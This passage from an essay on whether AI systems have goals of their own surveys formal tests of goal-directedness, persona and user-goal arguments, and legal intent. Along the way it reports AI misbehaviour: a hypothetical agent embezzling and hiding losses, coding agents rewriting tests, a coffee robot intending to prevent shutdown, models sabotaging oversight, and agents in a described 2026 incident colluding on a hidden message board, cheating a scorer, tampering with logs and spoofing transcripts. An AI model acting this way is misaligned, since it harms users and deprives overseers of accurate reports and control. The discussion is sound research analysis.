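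Keshet is right that picking at random isn't choosing, but the randomness isn't essential. Engineers can make the program always take the most probable token, and this doesn't seem to make a model any more or less committed to what it writes. Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on answers it has produced by sampling.

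The lack of commitment is a more serious objection. The woman with the dentist's appointment predicts that she will go, and her intention also rules out other plans. A coding agent's written plan can do the same, but the agent might follow any plan that someone put in its place. The commitment would seem to belong to the text rather than the agent. But a forgetful person who relies on her diary could be fooled in the same way, and she still intends to keep her appointments.

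Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which requires more than intentions. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to recognise an action as its own and endorse or reject it. A rat presumably can't do this, though it can plausibly have a simple intention to get food. A language model could therefore fail Keshet's test and still have simple intentions like the rat's.

### Whether the goals belong to the users

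When a coding agent searches for a file, it may be doing so to fix a bug, and it is fixing the bug because a user asked it to. A sceptic could argue from this that the goal is really the user's:

1. A system's smaller goals, such as finding a file, make sense only as steps in its task.
2. A person sets the task.
3. A goal is a system's own only if the system cares about the result, apart from what that person wants.
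4. Current AI systems don't care about anything in this way.
5. So their goals are really the goals of the people who use them.

Several researchers defend parts of this argument. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) say that for a system to be an agent, some things must be "up to" it. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether to explore. They also think an agent's actions must depend on its individual experience. In their view, the language models of the time did not qualify, though models with a memory and suitable tools might. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call a system an "agentic tool" if it pursues goals with some independence but its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. Goldstein and Levinstein also count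 goals set by a user's prompt as a reason for doubt.

Step 2 doesn't show much by itself. If a manager asks an employee to book a hotel room, the employee intends to book one and will try another hotel if the first is full. The intention is hers even though the task came from someone else. A sceptic can reply that she took on the task because she cares about something else, such as keeping her job, so step 3 matters most.

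A rat provides the best support for step 3. Food matters to the rat because its body needs it, and the rat works harder for food when hungry. A coding agent has no comparable need for a bug to disappear. But if "caring" means having feelings about the result, step 3 makes goals depend on consciousness, a much stronger requirement than Okasha's, which is an inner state that represents a goal. "Caring" could also mean steadily favouring a result and working towards it without being asked. In that case, training might produce it, and only evidence about particular systems can show whether step 4 is true.

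The argument is most convincing when a system does only what its user wants. It is less convincing for the models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat, which became more likely to sabotage oversight. This doesn't prove that the models had an aim, but if they did, it is hard to see how it could have been the aim of the people trying to oversee them.

### Who has a persona's aims

Learned personas are a good test of the users'-goals argument because they can bring tendencies the user never asked for into a task. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on bad advice about cars, and this strengthens a malicious character learned in pretraining. A shopkeeper asks the resulting agent to do her accounts. It does them but also moves small sums into another account. When the bank blocks a transfer, the agent finds another route and changes the books to hide the loss. Studies of emergent misalignment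 have not shown behavior this persistent, but if an agent did behave like this, people would reasonably say that it was trying to get the money. That aim could belong to the user, the developer, the character or the model.

The case for attributing the intention to the user is that prompts can call up characters. If the shopkeeper had told the agent to play an embezzler, perhaps to test her bank's security, she would have wanted the transfers, and the agent would have been carrying out her aim. But here she wanted honest accounts and is losing money. Lederman and Mahowald's objection about new names also applies, since a random process could have produced the same prompt and the agent would have behaved the same way.

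A developer's intentions can cover cases the developer never thought about. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a thermometer that shows a temperature nobody has ever considered. The number still stands for that temperature because the maker intended the numbers to work that way. Likewise, if a developer trained a model to steal, stealing would still be the developer's aim when the model found a new method. But this company didn't want its model to steal. It may still be responsible for the losses, and Keshet thinks that responsibility for such systems remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. A company can be responsible without having the aim, just as a dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites a visitor, even though the owner didn't want it to.

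The character would explain why the thefts go together with other behaviour, such as recommending crimes. If removing the character also stopped the thefts, this would be good evidence that the aim was part of the character. If each session contains a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, the character could have real aims for as long as the session lasts. But a character can want something that nobody really wants, as when an actor plays a thief. The model also learned the character by predicting text, so on Butlin's account it only imitates the pursuit of goals, unless later training rewarded the character's actions for their results. The badly trained models that Costa and Vicente questioned also gave such inconsistent answers that they may not have had a stable character.

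The case for attributing the intention to the model is that the model produces all the behavior, whichever character it is writing as. Butlin similarly assigns goals to whole systems because whole systems interact with their surroundings. This case would be strong if the model kept diverting money even when writing as an honest accountant. But if the thefts stopped whenever the character changed, saying that the model wants money would be misleading, since in most conversations it would do nothing to get any.

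In the shopkeeper's case, neither the user nor the developer seems to have the aim, because both would stop the thefts if they knew about them. The character is one of the ways the model can behave, so whether we attribute the aim to the character or to the model matters less than it seems. If the thefts depend on the character, the model probably has the aim while it is running as that character, just as a person who wants to smoke only when drunk still has that desire while drunk.

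The character's origin in other people's writing doesn't change this. Like the girl's concept of democracy, an aim, good or bad, can come from elsewhere and then guide a system without anyone's support. So even if the persona selection model is right that a chatbot's Assistant is a refined version of a character from pretraining, the Assistant could still have aims of its own.

### Agency and moral standing

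On some views, whether a system has aims of its own affects whether anyone can wrong it. Goldstein and Levinstein note that one important account of harm is based on whether desires are satisfied, so on that account no one could harm a system that had no desires. They add that more may be required, such as consciousness. Freire and colleagues warn that attributing agency to a system doesn't imply that it has experiences or welfare. Agency in Butlin's minimal sense seems too little for moral standing, because a program that learned Atari games from the score would have it. A view that bases moral standing on agency alone therefore needs a richer kind, but it shouldn't require everything Keshet requires for moral responsibility, since people can wrong a baby, who isn't responsible for anything.

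If having aims of the right kind were enough for a system to have intentions of its own, it would also matter what has those aims, which could be a separate agent in each session, the model, or the character. If each session contains a separate agent, a popular chatbot involves an enormous number of agents, and closing a conversation might end one of them. If the model is the agent, closing a conversation interrupts at most one of the many things it is doing, and retraining the shopkeeper's system to remove the thief would change the agent's character. If the character is the agent, that retraining would get rid of the agent.

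## Testing for a goal in a system made of reused parts

The shopkeeper's agent was an invented case in which all of the agent's behaviour pointed to one aim. With a real system, an observer has to work out from limited tests whether it is pursuing a goal and, if so, which one. Reuse makes this harder, because behaviour that looks aimed at a result may come from a part that originally did something else. Since 2022, researchers have proposed formal tests that don't require first deciding what a network's states mean.

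### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have had a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slides the opposite way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

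0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. Choosing left then gives it the 70% chance. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will switch to left, so it passes the test. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

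The mouse's switch shows that it cares where it lands, but position may be only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate means from ends by breaking the link between them. If the mouse gets the cheese wherever it lands, and it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it wanted the position only for the cheese.

Whether a thermostat passes the test for agency depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. If someone connects a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater, it still switches the machine on when the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its creation process pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced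 a different policy, but the finished policy generally doesn't adapt. They consider this dependence on the creation process an insight, because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

If the test includes the maker, however, a turtle together with natural selection seems to pass too, because selection would probably have favoured turtles that dug differently if sand had behaved differently. Selection has no aims, so passing in this way shows only that something shaped the behaviour according to its results, which is also true of a heart. Anyone who wants to know whether a network has a goal of its own has to test the finished network.

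Some networks could pass this test after their training has ended. A chatbot's weights usually stay the same while people use it, but it can respond to what it reads. If a user tells a coding agent that a command for copying files now deletes them, the agent may avoid the command without further training.

The test's result also depends on which facts the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its final goal. And if a person and a robot want exactly the same thing, the procedure treats them as one agent, a mistake that Kenton and colleagues hope to correct. So we can't yet use it to determine whether a helpful assistant's goal belongs to the assistant or to its user.

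### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the interpretationist standard, whether attributing a goal helps to predict behaviour, into a number in four steps:

1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each level of success at that goal, work out the most random behaviour that achieves it. This builds in as few other assumptions as possible.
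3. Find which of these patterns best predicts the system's actual behaviour.
4. Subtract how well pure chance would predict it.

For a single decision, the result is

score = average of [ln(probability the pattern gave to the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a mouse has two possible moves and goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The pattern that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, while chance gives each move a probability of one half. The score is

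0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The unit is the nat, a measure of information like the bit but based on natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten scores as high as one that seeks it as often, because knowing where the cheese is helps predict both mice's behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on the avoiding mouse's score would distinguish the two. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

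The score doesn't depend on a system's history, because the calculation uses only the probabilities of its present actions. If one mouse was born seeking cheese, another learned to, and a third came together by accident like Swampman, all three score 0.37 as long as they go towards the cheese 90% of the time. A network that learned a game from the points it earned and a second network that only copies the first one's moves also get the same score, although Butlin would call only the first an agent.

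A score on a test for a goal describes only the situations in which it was measured, so a system's history can help predict what it will do in others, even for someone who thinks a goal's origin is irrelevant to whether it exists now. For example, a practised rat and a beginner can press a lever equally often until the food goes bad. Knowing how much each has practised gives us a reason to expect a difference before it appears.

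An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that the goal that best fits a system can differ from the one its designer set. A simulated agent had to reach a target area in a small grid without falling off a cliff. When the target was a single square, the designer's goal scored 37.8 at predicting the best policy. When the target was four squares long, that score fell to 18.9, but a computer search for other goals found one that scored about 35. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal narrower than the designer's described it better.

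The choice of what to measure can also make the result meaningless. If the test allows enough possible goals, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little use in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

### Whether the outcome was the reason

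A system can predictably cause something without intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tries to capture the difference. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to act as it does if that outcome were guaranteed another way.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the payment is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4, the fire leaves him 6 better off than doing nothing.

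| What someone guarantees in advance | Bob's gain from the fire | Bob's gain from doing nothing | Did Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | Not applicable |
| The insurance payment | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| The destruction of Alice's car | 6 | 0 | No |

Bob intended to get the money, because he would not set fire to the garage if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

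Under this definition, an agent can intend the means to a goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already in the machine. By the same reasoning, it can intend to stop people from switching it off before it has finished. Some people act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, like a donor who wants to help, to impress friends and to pay less tax. In these cases, the intended outcomes are the smallest group that would together remove the reason to act if they were already achieved.

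A test for a goal also has to take account of the agent's beliefs. In an example Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Considering beliefs handles the problem of Oedipus better than a vervet's alarm call does, but only if the researcher already knows what the agent believes.

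Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test for systems whose beliefs nobody can inspect. The experimenter secures the outcome in advance and watches whether the system changes what it does. This is in effect the reverse of outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter spoils the outcome. The behavioural version provably agrees with the original only for an agent that always does the best thing possible, however its surroundings change, and that never changes its behaviour without something to gain. Real systems can at most approximate such an agent.

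The researchers tried the behavioural version of the test on GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it discussed the aspirin. Under the test, this meant GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance. In another conversation, the researchers instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped dropping hints once the user said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple".

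In a third result, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to what the text was about. Applied naively, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, which is much harder to believe than the first two results. Telling a language model that an outcome is already secured also changes the prompt, so the model may be reacting to the new words.

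The heart attack result could have a similar explanation. In medical writing, people usually discuss what to do while waiting for an ambulance only after someone has called one, so a model that had merely learned how such conversations go might make the same switch. Even a genuine pass would show only that the model acts with an intention, because that is the kind of intention Ward and colleagues define. They set aside intentions for the future, such as the patient's intention to go to the dentist on Thursday.

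### The agent that ignored the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent by rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

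They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports the same result and a remedy. An agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. In *CoinRun* (2023), another agent learned to go for the coin by training further on the changed levels, without reward information from them.

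While the coin was always at the end, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the original agent's moves about equally well, so no score based on those levels could have distinguished the two goals. Moving the coin made it possible to tell them apart. Ward and colleagues point out that when someone put the coin right in front of the original agent, it ran on as before, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for running. The agent with more varied training changed course.

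A theory of selected functions gives a different answer. Training kept the habit of running right because it led to the coin, so the habit's function was to get the coin. The system's behavior when running right no longer leads to the coin is a better guide to its goal, as with the kimu that climb a hill to see red.

The experiment is better at ruling out a goal than at identifying one. The agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may just have had a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles.

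### One behaviour with three possible causes

Language models have more old parts than a CoinRun agent does, so their behavior has more possible explanations to tell apart. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. When a test fails, the agent sometimes rewrites the test instead of fixing the program. Its goal might be to make the tests pass. It might be writing as a careless programmer would, having learned that character from the web. Or it might have a habit of rewriting tests because doing so earned rewards during training.

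| Why the agent rewrites tests | If the program will count as passing anyway | If researchers remove the careless character | If nobody can edit the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a pass | It stops | It continues, unless the aim belongs to the character | It looks for another way to pass |
| It follows the character's script | It does whatever such a character would do | It stops | It does whatever such a character would do |
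| It has a habit | It continues | It probably continues | It keeps trying, or gets stuck |

These explanations can overlap, since a character can have aims and an agent can carry out a plan partly through habit. The predictions are only as reliable as the interventions, and removing a character may damage other things, as it did in Nadaf's experiment. No single column separates all three explanations. For example, an agent that stops when a pass is certain could be following a script in which the programmer relaxes at that point, so a researcher would need to try situations that the script is unlikely to cover.

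Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to list the possible motives before testing for them. In their behavioural selection model, a motive gains influence during training if the behaviour it leads to scores well. An AI that aims for high scores will do well, as will one that has a different, later goal and scores well now so that training doesn't change that goal. A mix of drives and habits with no single aim behind it will also do well if it happens to produce the right behaviour.

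Motives that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so reward alone can't determine which one the network acquires. That presumably depends on how easily training can reach each motive from where the network starts. If the network can already write in the character of a careless programmer, strengthening that character may take a smaller change than building a new desire for high scores. This is a reason to test for the character early, but it isn't evidence that the character is responsible for the behaviour.

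### Whether anyone can measure goals

Later work has tried to address the weaknesses of purely behavioural scores. A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try, and only a lack of effort is evidence about its goals. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues first measured what models could do, then estimated how well they would do on a larger task if they fully used those abilities. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most fell short of that level. The method measures willingness to pursue a goal somebody has set, so it wouldn't reveal a goal that nobody had thought of.

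*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents in changed environments and on tasks with several goals, and also analyses what they represent internally. It includes the internal analysis because a system with bad aims might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served those aims.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goals objectively. They argue that a goal can always be described more finely. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also argue that the simple score assumes a single agent in a world that doesn't react strategically. When two mice compete for the same cheese, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on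 what the other expects of it, and the calculations soon become impossible.

They also argue that different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points and weren't pursuing anything. Such internal differences are also less of a problem when comparing models fine-tuned from the same base model. If these models reuse the same old structure, researchers can look for it in the same place, as several of the persona studies did when they compared a model before and after training.

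A harder objection is that a system may have no inner representation of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animals had got through a task, whatever the goal was. A mouse like this could reach its goal without any inner state that represents it. Okasha suggests that such a state may be what goal-directed systems share. If many systems lack one, his proposal would have to be broadened to include a sense of progress.

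Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a model of an agent fits the system. They prefer to observe how agents behave together in realistic simulations. They are right that no single number measures how much a mouse wants cheese, but many practical questions are narrower. For example, we can move the cheese to another square and see whether the mouse follows it, and the result is a fact about the mouse however we describe hunger.

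### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to want

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. In their report of 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) infer that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, which would have been the more obvious guess.

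Greenblatt (2026) briefly summarizes the report, including some of its evidence. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

An interest in the scorer predicts this behaviour much better than a wish to steal the answers. Agents that wanted only the answers would have had little reason to spend days studying how the test scored them. The early cheat also works as a rough, accidental version of Ward and colleagues' test, because the agents already had a substitute for the answers and carried on anyway. But a genuine answer might have got past a scorer that rejected cheats, so the cheat alone doesn't rule out theft as a motive. The days of work on the scorer are stronger evidence.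 A cleaner test would give similar agents a full description of the scorer, in a closed simulation, and check whether they still tried to get one by other means.

Written records can mislead investigators, even when the agents wrote them. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account of METR's report by the technology company noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. How the agents spent their time is therefore better evidence of a goal than their descriptions of what they were doing.

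The finding is also about a means to an end, since the agents presumably wanted knowledge of a scorer so that their cheats would count and earn a high score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an end only through certain means, its behaviour will look at least as strongly aimed at the means as at the end. So we can be fairly confident that the agents had the intermediate goal and still not know what further goal it served.

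All three explanations of the coding agent's behavior are possible here too. The agents might have wanted a high score. They might have been writing as hackers, who in stories usually keep going when they are blocked. Or training might have rewarded them for fooling scorers until it became a habit. An agent that joined late could also have picked up a plan from the others' posts on the message board, so that its aim began outside it. Like the employee who books a hotel room, such an agent could still have made the plan its own.

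The evidence does count against a single fixed routine, because the agents continued past their first success and tried different ways to influence the scorer. Over several days, they showed the plasticity and persistence that Nagel described, which is stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the single answers in most studies of emergent misalignment.

### What counts as intent in law

A court may not need any of these tests to decide who pays for damage. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been just a description of inner states. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to companies, which have no minds, and use it to decide whom to blame and which agreements to enforce.

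They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, lists them:

- *Autonomy and initiative*: how far the system went beyond what a person had directed.
- *Goal persistence*: whether it kept pushing towards an objective past obstacles.
- *Inducement of reliance*: whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional attachment.
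- *Opacity*: whether anyone, including its makers, can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- *Deployment context*: for example, whether it works in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people.

No court has adopted these as a test. Persistence is close to what Nagel, and MacDermott and colleagues, look for, but reliance and context have nothing to do with whether a system has a goal. A chatbot has the same goals, if any, whether lonely teenagers trust it or researchers run it in a laboratory, though its makers may owe the teenagers more care. When nobody can explain a network, its goals remain unknown to researchers, but the lack of an explanation can itself be relevant to how a court should treat the conduct.

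Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, focus more on behaviour. They define intentionality, for accountability purposes, as a profile of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They argue that designers' choices affect how much of it a system has. Commitment over time is the part of an ordinary intention that Ward and colleagues leave out.

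Gervais and Nay think an AI system's conduct can have legal consequences while the responsibility stays with the people and companies that build, deploy or use it. They don't want to make AI systems legal persons. According to the Mondaq article, a California law signed in October 2025 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. In Canada, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

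Under a law like California's, the company that fine-tuned the shopkeeper's agent couldn't defend itself by proving that the aim of stealing was the model's own. The shopkeeper could seek her money back without showing whether the thefts came from a goal, a character or a habit. But an engineer trying to stop the agent from stealing again would need to know, because retraining a character and breaking a habit may take different work.
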